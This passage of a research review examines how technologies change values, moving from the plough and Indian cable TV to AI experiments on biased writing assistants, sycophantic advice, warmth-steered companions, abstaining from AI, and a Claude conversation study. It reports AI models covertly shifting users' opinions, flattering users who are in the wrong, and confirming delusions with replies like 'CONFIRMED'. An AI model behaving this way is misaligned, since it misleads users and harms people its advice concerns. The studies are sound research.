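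After cable television reached their villages, women in India came to accept wife-beating in fewer situations and became less likely to want their next child to be a boy, according to *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), the NBER's summary of a working paper. They also gained autonomy and had fewer births, mainly because they waited longer between them. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education.

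Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of these results, but found no effect on uneducated women. When they used theory to decide which survey answers to combine into a single score, the effect on attitudes to violence shrank and the effect on autonomy became weaker. They also found errors in the school enrolment figures. They doubted that the sample was large enough to detect some effects, so their result for uneducated women is only weak evidence that cable left those women's attitudes unchanged.

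An earlier report, *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, found that cable increased women's autonomy specifically in households that owned no television. These women may have watched with neighbours, or picked up new expectations from people who had. The result may also be a coincidence, because a researcher who examines enough subgroups will eventually find one that stands out. Researchers can guard against this with a pre-analysis plan, in which they choose their comparisons in advance. The original study had no such plan, as a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog pointed out.

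*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) applied a similar method to Brazil over a longer period. Rede Globo, the network that made nearly all of the country's soap operas, reached different areas in different years, and most families in its soap operas were small. In census data from 1970 to 1991, women in areas that received the signal had lower fertility, especially poorer women and those in the middle or later part of their childbearing years. The names parents gave their children suggested that the soap operas had influenced them, and not just television in general. But a woman who has fewer children may have new values, or she may have wanted a small family all along and learned from television that other people would accept it.

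### How fast values change and how long they last

These cases span very different lengths of time. The Indian study found changes within three years, and the Brazilian one covers about two decades. In Britain, pistols replaced swords during the eighteenth century, and duelling had ended by the middle of the nineteenth. The plough came into use in Mesopotamia around the fourth millennium BCE, and its effects may persist today.

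The Indian data show how soon attitudes changed but not whether the change lasted. The difference associated with the plough has lasted, but its speed of onset is unknown because the database doesn't record when most groups adopted the plough.

A norm can also last for centuries and then change quickly. Among American women aged 35 to 44, participation in the labour force rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970. This 21-point rise is larger than the 12 points that Alesina and colleagues attribute to the plough in their main comparison of countries. Long persistence is therefore poor evidence of value lock-in, which requires that people can no longer correct their values.

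### Which cases show more than change

Duelling is the clearest example of an emergent effect, if Appiah's explanation is right. On his account, gentlemen valued duelling because other people were excluded from it, and it took many duels between tradesmen, not just one, to make it vulgar. This effect is hard to call a harm, though, because it led gentlemen to stop shooting at each other.

The plough's effects are relational because they concern what men and women expect of each other and who has power over whom. Hopster and colleagues report that plough-using societies are more likely to have dowries, which the bride's parents pay to the groom's family. Dowries give parents a reason to prefer sons and spend more on them, and in such societies more females than males die.

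Whether the plough's effects are also recursive depends on why they lasted. Alesina and colleagues give three possible reasons. People who believe that women belong at home may pass laws that keep them there, or they may build up industries that rely on male strength. Both outcomes make the belief more useful and so help to preserve it. The third possibility is that parents pass beliefs on to their children. The comparison of immigrants' daughters was designed to isolate this possibility by holding laws and industries constant, so it supports inheritance within families but provides no evidence for either feedback loop.

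The evidence on the pill and television mostly shows changes in values rather than harms. Critics do object that the pill left women with most of the responsibility for contraception, which is a relational harm. In India, if the result for households without a television is real and came from contact with neighbours, some of cable's effect spread from person to person. This would resemble Granovetter's chains of imitation, but nobody has shown that it happened.

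Most people would also consider several of these changes improvements, such as the end of duelling and of the acceptance of wife-beating. They are evidence that technology can change values, but not that it does harm. The change brought by the plough is the only completed one in which the new values themselves look harmful. Even there, Hopster and colleagues point out that nobody knows how equal men and women were before the plough. It may have made some societies less equal, or it may have stopped them from becoming as equal as others did.

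### Cases chosen because something changed

Hopster and colleagues started with large moral changes and looked for technology's role in them. They acknowledge that they chose cases in which technology seemed at first sight to have played a part. This is a reasonable way to learn how technology can contribute to moral change, but it can't show how often it does, because they could have found the same cases even if nearly all widely used technologies had left morals unchanged.

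The economists' studies are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare people with and without the technology, and could have found no difference. But researchers usually study technologies they expect to matter, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. To estimate how often technologies change values, researchers would have to select technologies without knowing their effects.

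Most of the evidence also concerns behaviour, which depends on wages, childcare and the law as well as on values. Surveys measure values more directly, but people don't always answer them honestly. After watching city families on television, a woman may change her mind about wife-beating, or she may just learn which answer an educated interviewer would approve of.

### What carries over to AI

These studies offer models for research on AI assistants. Researchers could compare changes in attitudes among people who gain access at different times, and could survey non-users in the same households and neighbourhoods. They could also check whether children pick up their parents' new norms. The plough study suggests that norms passed on this way could survive long after the product that encouraged them is gone.

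AI's effect on values is harder to measure by comparing people with and without access. Cable television reached Indian villages at different times, but a company can offer an AI assistant to everyone with a phone on the same day. Most people in rich countries who don't use one have therefore chosen not to, and their values may already have differed from those of users.

Everyone who watched a soap opera saw the same episode, but an AI assistant adapts its replies to each user, so two sisters who ask about the same quarrel may get opposite advice. If half the users became 10 points more trusting of their families and the other half 10 points less, the average change would be zero, and a study designed like the one in India would find no effect. Researchers would need records of the conversations to know what the assistant told each person.

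A soap opera also can't reply to a viewer who disagrees with it. An AI assistant can answer the objection, which might make it better than television at changing people's minds. It can also agree with the user, which might strengthen the values they already have. Earlier technologies offer little evidence about which effect would be larger, because ploughs, pistols and television programmes couldn't respond to people. Long-term evidence about assistants is also difficult to collect. Ploughing required similar work from farmers for centuries, but AI companies replace their models so often that the assistant people used at the start of a three-year study might no longer exist by the end.

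## Controlled experiments with AI systems

Researchers can randomly assign people to one version of an AI system, another version or none, which they cannot do for the societies that historically adopted the plough. Random assignment means that the groups differ only by chance before the experiment starts. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the system is the likely cause. Most of these experiments have lasted a single session, and the longer ones a few weeks.

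### Writing with a biased assistant

An early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asked 1,506 people to reply to a social media post about social media's effects on society. A control group wrote alone, and the others used an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. Language models were much weaker then. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people.

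*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment in detail. In it, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions from an AI assistant as they typed, each about 24 words long and in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read the same arguments as a list before they began. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written without help. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

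The second experiment recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The views of people who used the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's didn't change. Warning users about the assistant's bias made no difference, whether before or after they wrote. Most users thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them, so someone who judges a change in views by how it came about would object to this one.

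Dolan reports that views shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. That result is less secure than the main one because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may have had different views on testing to begin with. Williams-Ceci also says that the experiments can't show why writing changed people's minds. Participants may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had one side's arguments fresh in mind. In the last case, the effect could fade within hours, and the experiments didn't test how long it lasted.

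People may also let an assistant speak for them without changing their minds. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political proposals, and an AI model turned each opinion into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected what they thought. Participants changed it only 23 per cent of the time, and usually very little. This is evidence about wording rather than belief, but readers may take the wording as a sign of what people around them believe.

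### Agreeable advice about a quarrel

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common it was in 11 models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

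Two experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Reading a reply to an imagined dispute had larger effects, of about two points and one and a half points respectively. The live conversations are a better guide to ordinary use because participants drew on their own memories of what had happened.

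Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If Maria got this kind of advice about her sister, she might avoid her sister and return to the assistant, and the harm would then be recursive as well as relational. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation, so they don't know who eventually apologised, and the other person in each quarrel did not take part in the study. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 has a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all, but it also examines the effect of a single interaction.

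It is also unclear whether people respond to the praise or to the lack of an objection. In the reading experiment, the alternative to flattery was a reply telling participants they were wrong. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instead compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one that set out several perspectives without taking sides. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict once, those with the sycophantic model didn't blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that part of the damage comes from a flattering adviser not telling people they are wrong.

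### A bias that passes from people to machines and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people and machines can make each other more biased. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers then gave that answer for 65 per cent of new sets.

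Next, new participants judged 300 sets of faces with this program. On their own they had shown no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the program, the figure averaged 56 per cent and reached 61 per cent in the last block of trials. They gave each of these answers before seeing the program's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias.

The program exaggerated the bias because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a bias of 3 percentage points added, it reproduced a bias of exactly 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same small bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because always choosing the more common answer is the most accurate strategy when the data contain no other pattern.

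Participants who studied earlier participants' answers instead of working with the program became no more biased than the people they had learned from. When participants worked with the program but believed it was a person, their bias grew less than when they knew it was a program. So the effect depended partly on the program's behaviour and partly on how people regarded AI.

In one pass from people to program to new people, the bias grew from about 3 points to an average of about 6. If every further pass doubled it again, g in the formula for recursive harm would be 2, and the bias would grow until everybody called every face sad. But no one trained another program on the second group's answers, so the experiment shows the parts of a loop but not that the loop would continue. The loop can also help people, because participants who used an accurate program became more accurate themselves.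 Researchers can check both the people and the program because whether a set of faces is sad on average has a correct answer, unlike whether friends ought to confide in each other.

### Moral judgments two weeks later

The experiment that comes closest to measuring values, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), had only 53 participants, all young people in Hong Kong. They rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects.

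The first chatbot argued for leniency toward acts a participant had rated above 5 and for strictness toward acts rated below 5. Ratings of the acts it defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 about two weeks later. Ratings of the acts it condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7, though only 26 participants had rated any act low enough to be in this group. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed. The further changes after the first day were too small to distinguish from chance, although Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened with time. Opinions about how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

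This design makes it harder to tell how much the chatbot changed people's ratings. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, whatever happens in between, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle. The comparison acts provide less evidence against this explanation than they seem to, because their average rating was already close to the middle and would have stayed there even if high ratings had drifted down and low ones up. Teng and colleagues say further analyses exclude this explanation, but a better design would have the chatbot sometimes argue for the more extreme view.

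The researchers also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. That doesn't follow, since people can notice persuasion and still find a chatbot likable and convincing.

Even if the result holds up, it concerns judgments of particular acts. Someone might become more lenient towards the manager because the chatbot suggested an excuse for him. A change in values should also appear in judgments of acts that nobody had discussed, such as a teacher favouring her nephew.

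### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI at all. Those with a model had 12 conversations about personal matters, often something possibly unwise that they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three models ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI system.

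People who used the sycophantic model came to see it as almost as good to turn to with a personal problem as their friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than it was for people who used the neutral model. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 on another seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. That difference is 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 42nd percentile.

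They didn't spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction was associated with how much better understood participants felt by other people than by the AI. This gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that effortless understanding may raise the standard by which people judge their friends.

This would be an early sign of the change imagined in Maria's case, in which her friends' rambling advice starts to look like a poor version of the assistant's. But the researchers had classed satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, and three of their four main outcomes showed no effect. Participants were no less intellectually humble, felt no less understood by other people and didn't rate themselves more highly relative to the average person. A lower rating of one's social life could also mean either that the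 standard rose or that the experience got worse. To tell which, researchers would have to ask participants what they expect of a good friend.

Offering people a choice may not protect them. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three models without labels, and 55 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they didn't say its advice was more useful.

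### Liking an AI less and missing it more

The most elaborate trial concerns relationship-seeking AI, meaning a system whose replies show personality, simulated feeling and personal investment in the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, wanted to vary this behaviour as precisely as a pharmacologist varies a dose. While a language model works out a reply, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes the replies warmer or colder when added to these activations:

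new activations = original activations + λv

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The researchers used steering instead of written instructions for each personality because users can get a model to abandon its instructions. In their tests, asking a steered model to change its manner had almost no effect, while the same request shifted the behavior of models given written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale.

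In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, was far behind the leading systems even then, but the method requires access to a model's internal workings.

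At first, people rated the warmer models (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm models more helpful. Yet the warm models made people sadder when the week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

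About 23 per cent of individual participants showed this pattern, becoming more attached to the AI while enjoying it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, one more will show the pattern. By far the largest group, at 45 per cent, came to both like and want the AI more. Their growing attachment might just be a normal part of getting to know something they enjoy. Kirk and colleagues are sceptical, because people felt less understood by the AI over the weeks, whereas in a deepening friendship one would expect them to feel more understood.

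Some of the evidence for rising attachment has other possible explanations. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both access to the model and a paid daily activity. Losing the paid activity may have saddened people in every group, but it can't explain why the warm models had a stronger effect, since everyone was paid. The steering also made the model more sycophantic, however, so people may have grown attached to being agreed with rather than to the show of friendship.

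Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44 per cent did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But participants weren't randomly assigned to the trials, so this comparison is weaker than the one between doses.

### The dose that works best

More warmth wasn't always more attractive. Enjoyment, attachment and the tendency to see the AI as a friend all peaked at a moderate dose. To describe this, Kirk and colleagues fitted curves in which the outcome depends on λ, λ² and λ³. With invented numbers, such a curve might be

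change in attachment = 6λ − 3λ² − 4λ³

Near zero the first term dominates, so a little more warmth increases attachment. The two negative terms matter more as λ increases, and attachment peaks at λ = 0.5, where the slope, 6 − 6λ − 12λ², is zero. Attachment there is 1.75 points higher than with the ordinary model, but at λ = 1 it is 1 point lower.

In the trial, a λ of 0.5 also had the strongest effect of the five doses, though the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5 because nobody tested the doses in between. The researchers scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 on the same behaviour and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3. On this evidence, a company that made such a model slightly warmer would increase its users' attachment, but making it much warmer would put them off.

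### Wanting more AI companionship

After four weeks, people who had used the warm models rated their likelihood of seeking companionship from AI in future about 6 points higher out of 100. A month of personal conversations had a similar effect compared with a month of political ones. A single session with a warm model had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that AI companionship may therefore create its own demand. This would require people to act on their intentions and further use to strengthen those intentions, but the trial ended before either could happen.

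The warm models improved participants' mood right after a conversation, but by less each time. Over the month, the estimated difference in emotional health between people using warm and cold models was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a sizeable average benefit or harm is unlikely. Social health, which combined loneliness and contact with others, showed no clear difference either. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. None of these results compares using AI with not using it.

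*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial with broadly consistent results. The trial assigned people to different voices and different kinds of conversation. In the week-by-week analysis, none of these assignments clearly affected loneliness, time with others, emotional dependence or problematic use. However, people who used the chatbot for longer each day became slightly lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the analysis adjusted for their starting levels.

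However, the participants chose how long to talk, so that result, like a correlation in a survey, doesn't establish cause. For example, someone having a bad week may both withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot. Both trials randomly assigned the kind of AI people talked to, but not how much they used it.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and paid them to do so. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. They included the one-day group because people who know they are in an experiment may report what they think the researchers hope to hear, which is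 less likely to distort the comparison if both groups give something up.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, about half the size of the effect on social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial. People in this group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. In the daily surveys, the difference in socialising grew over time. People in the 14-day group worked no less, and their general wellbeing and emotional state didn't change.

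Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks. When asked what they used it for most often, 84 per cent said productivity, and only about 3 per cent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. People who had replaced their friends with a chatbot therefore can't be the main explanation for the result. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked the AI. Zhao and colleagues argue that requests like these help maintain relationships, even though people don't make them for that reason.

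This makes the trial more relevant to relational harm than its subject might suggest. An assistant's recipe may be as good as a mother's, and someone reviewing the conversation would find nothing wrong with it. If there is a loss, it is that the person no longer phones their mother to ask, and she would share in that loss. Zhao and colleagues questioned only the people who gave up AI, so they can't say whether the friends and relatives who heard from them more often were glad to.

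This explanation is uncertain, however. Only about 8 per cent of the written answers mentioned turning to people in place of AI, and 42 per cent described little or no change in their social lives. An analysis of whether extra socialising reduced loneliness supports the explanation, but it was exploratory. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a year-long survey of Character.AI users, also links heavier use to less in-person contact and, through that, to lower wellbeing, though it can't show which came first.

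The main result has weaknesses too. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. The 14-day group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group less than $6, which may be why 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of giving up AI would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted statistically for the dropouts and got similar results, but such adjustments depend on knowing how the people who left differed from the rest.

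Two weeks after the 14-day group could use AI again, its members were still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. They also reported using AI less than the other group, though the records some of them shared showed no clear difference. The effect may have lasted because people had got back into the habit of asking each other, or because they were still using AI less than before.

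The trial also provides good evidence against an advanced recursive harm, in which AI use leaves people's friendships so weak that they keep deteriorating without it. If participants had been harmed in this way, two weeks of abstinence should have done little good. But they became less lonely fairly soon, and those who had had their accounts longest improved most. On average, then, they could still recover whatever they had lost. This evidence covers only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, because the researchers excluded those who weren't.

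The result is consistent with that of Kirk and colleagues, who found no effect on social health. They compared warm and cold versions of an AI that people used for a few minutes a day, and did not try to change participants' use of other AI systems. If practical use is what displaces contact with others, making the AI warmer or colder would have little effect.

### Attitudes, attachment and behaviour

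These experiments measured outcomes that may depend on people's values but can change while those values stay the same. The table's right-hand column gives a result that would be better evidence of a change in values.

| Experiment | What changed | What kind of outcome it is | Better evidence of a change in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Views on testing, fracking and other policies | Attitude | Different views on other policies that raise the same issue of fairness or risk |
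| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to apologise | Intention | A lower opinion of apologies in general, including those one is owed |
| Glickman and Sharot | How sad faces looked | Perception | None, as the task doesn't involve values |
| Teng and colleagues | How immoral particular acts seemed | Moral judgment | The same shift for acts that nobody had discussed |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Where to take a problem, and satisfaction with social life | Preference and attitude | A new idea of what friends owe each other |
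| Kirk and colleagues | Sadness at parting, and plans to seek AI companionship | Attachment and preference | A belief that AI companionship is as good as friendship, for other people too |
| Zhao and colleagues | Loneliness and contact with others | Feeling and behaviour | A different view of whether it matters that people ask each other for help |

The trial by Kirk and colleagues did change how people classified AI. Those given the warm models moved 14 points out of 100 towards seeing their AI as a friend, though on average people still placed it closer to a tool. They also became slightly more likely, by 5 points, to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. Neither belief is a value, but people who come to think that an AI can suffer may conclude that they owe it something. That would be a conceptual change like the one that preceded new rules about organ donors. In this trial,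 the change in beliefs followed random assignment to a warm model.

Researchers could add most of the questions in the right-hand column to trials like these at little cost. They would also have to repeat the questions after months rather than weeks.

### Effects that reach the control group

These trials have another limit that better questions wouldn't remove. A randomised trial compares people who get a treatment with people who don't, and assumes that treating one person doesn't affect the others. That assumption is reasonable for a headache pill but much less so for a norm, because a change in a norm affects everybody who lives with it.

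Suppose that Y is how strongly a person expects friends to confide in each other, on a scale from 0 to 10. Let z be 1 if the person uses an AI assistant and 0 if not, and let p be the share of the people around them who use one. With invented numbers,

Y = 8 − 0.2z − 2p

Using an assistant lowers a person's own expectation by 0.2. Living among people who all use one lowers it by 2, because friends bring fewer troubles to each other and everyone gets used to it. Suppose researchers randomly choose who gets the assistant in a town where 60 per cent of people end up with it. Users will score 8 − 0.2 − 1.2 = 6.6 and non-users 8 − 1.2 = 6.8. The trial will report an effect of 0.2, which leaves out the 1.2-point fall that the changed norm caused in both groups.

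In practice, the share p hardly varies. In their separate trials, Kirk, Ibrahim, Zhao and their respective colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up individually for paid research. Few participants are likely to have known each other, so the trials changed individuals' use of AI without changing their friends' use. The abstainers in the trial by Zhao and colleagues went without AI for two weeks while other people in their country still had it. If a whole circle of friends gave up AI together, they might turn to each other much more, or they might have too little time for all of each other's requests.

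Trials with individuals are still the right way to study some concerns about whole populations. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that many people using the same biased model could shift public opinion on a policy. If the model shifts each writer's view by half a point and the writers don't influence each other, the average shift among users is also half a point, and a trial with individuals will detect it. The trial would miss any further shift caused by people reading and imitating each other.

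To measure that part, researchers can randomise whole groups. If one set of towns gets the assistant and another does not, the average expectation in the example is 5.8 in the first set and 8 in the second. The difference of 2.2 includes both effects. To separate them, researchers can randomly assign each town a high or low share of users, then randomly choose the users within it. Non-users would score 7.5 in a town where a quarter of people have the assistant and 6.5 where three quarters do. Since none of them uses it, the difference must come from the people around them. Because the study of cable television in India compared villages, it could detect an apparent effect on women whose own households had no television.

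The price is a much larger study. People in the same town resemble each other, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred people from a hundred towns. If each group has m members and ρ is the share of all variation that lies between groups, a trial of whole groups needs

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many people to be equally precise. With 20 towns, 100 people surveyed in each, and a ρ of 0.05, this factor is 5.95. The 2,000 participants would be worth about 336 in an ordinary trial, roughly half as many as Zhao and colleagues had, and they could only just detect the effect they found.

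A trial would be more practical in schools, workplaces and student residences than in towns, because their members see each other daily and whoever runs the place can decide which assistant to provide. But people also have friends elsewhere and AI on their own phones, which would reduce some of the difference between groups. And if Granovetter's threshold model describes reasonably well how norms spread, similar groups may end up with very different norms, with confiding almost gone in one school and unaffected in the next. A trial would therefore need many groups to distinguish the assistant's effect from chance, and would have to question people who never used the assistant as carefully as those who did.

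## Observations of AI systems in everyday use

In most of the trials, researchers decided what people would discuss with an AI system and for how long. Company records and public forums show how people use these systems when nobody has set them a task. Most of this use is mundane. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing accounted for over three quarters of use, and relationships and personal reflection for only 1.9 per cent of messages. But Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* cites polling in which 27 per cent of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters, such as relationship advice or romantic chat, so personal use can involve a large share of people even if it accounts for few messages.

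### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations held with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest could be disempowered in any of these ways. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or she might still want to save the forest but submit an assistant-drafted public comment that doesn't express her view.

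A transcript rarely reveals the user's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation has one of these results. They compare it to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. Every consultation could therefore cause harm, but whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient would consider their own best interest.

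One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form of potential.

| Form | A severe case | Commonest pattern in moderate and severe cases | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or gives the user invented information | Agreeing with what the user already believes | 0.048% |
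| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | Verdicts on other people's character | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Complete messages for the user to send | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common form, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential daily.

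With moderate cases included, the rate varied widely by topic. It was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

Many of these conversations concerned someone who wasn't taking part in them. Claude's false or overconfident claims were most often about what another person thought or felt. In one group of conversations about romance, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. If Maria asked whether her sister was manipulating her, Claude would have only Maria's account, and a wrong answer would harm both sisters.

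Most of the conversations with reality distortion potential escalated. Users asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did, and they built further suspicions on its answer. Some eventually described elaborate surveillance by relatives or government agencies, and Claude gave replies such as "CONFIRMED". Recursive harms depend on this kind of feedback, although a transcript shows it only within one conversation. When users asked for moral verdicts, the conversation usually stayed at the same level.

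Small rating errors matter a lot when cases are this rare. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. If the model wrongly rated 0.05 per cent of all conversations as severe, about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent it flagged would be mistakes. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. The study is therefore a better guide to which topics carry the most risk than to the exact rates.

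### Why potential is not yet harm

Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say that things had gone wrong, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret and still believed it. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for such cases as a lower bound, because people who regret taking advice may not return to say so.

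The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a user had asked friends before acting on Claude's advice. They also couldn't tell whether the advice was good, because someone who leaves an abusive partner and someone who leaves a kind one after a bad week may produce very similar transcripts.

The definition is also open to dispute. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI risks disempowering them if it substitutes its own judgments, however well-intentioned. By that definition, an assistant that talked a bigot out of his prejudice might count as disempowering him. Pleasants's history raises the same difficulty for any standard that judges a change of values by how it came about.

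Two of the four researchers did the study as employees of Anthropic, which has an interest in low rates. One of its models rated users' conversations with its other models, and may be less likely to flag habits it shares with them. But the study needed the company's cooperation because outsiders have no access to the conversations, and some results are unflattering to the company. The other two researchers helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which predicts a much larger loss of human influence. The team published the rating model's instructions, so other companies can run the same analysis on their own records, though outsiders can't check the original conversations.

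### More flagged conversations, and better ratings for them

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Personal topics became more common in this period, but the rate also rose within those topics. The increase began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for several months, so the new models alone can't explain it.

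Sharma and colleagues point out that the share of disempowering conversations could rise just because the models got better at ordinary tasks. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a new model no longer makes those mistakes, users rate only the other 600 conversations, and the disempowering share rises from 5 to 8.3 per cent even though the number is still 50. Users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, which would be a real change in how they treat it.

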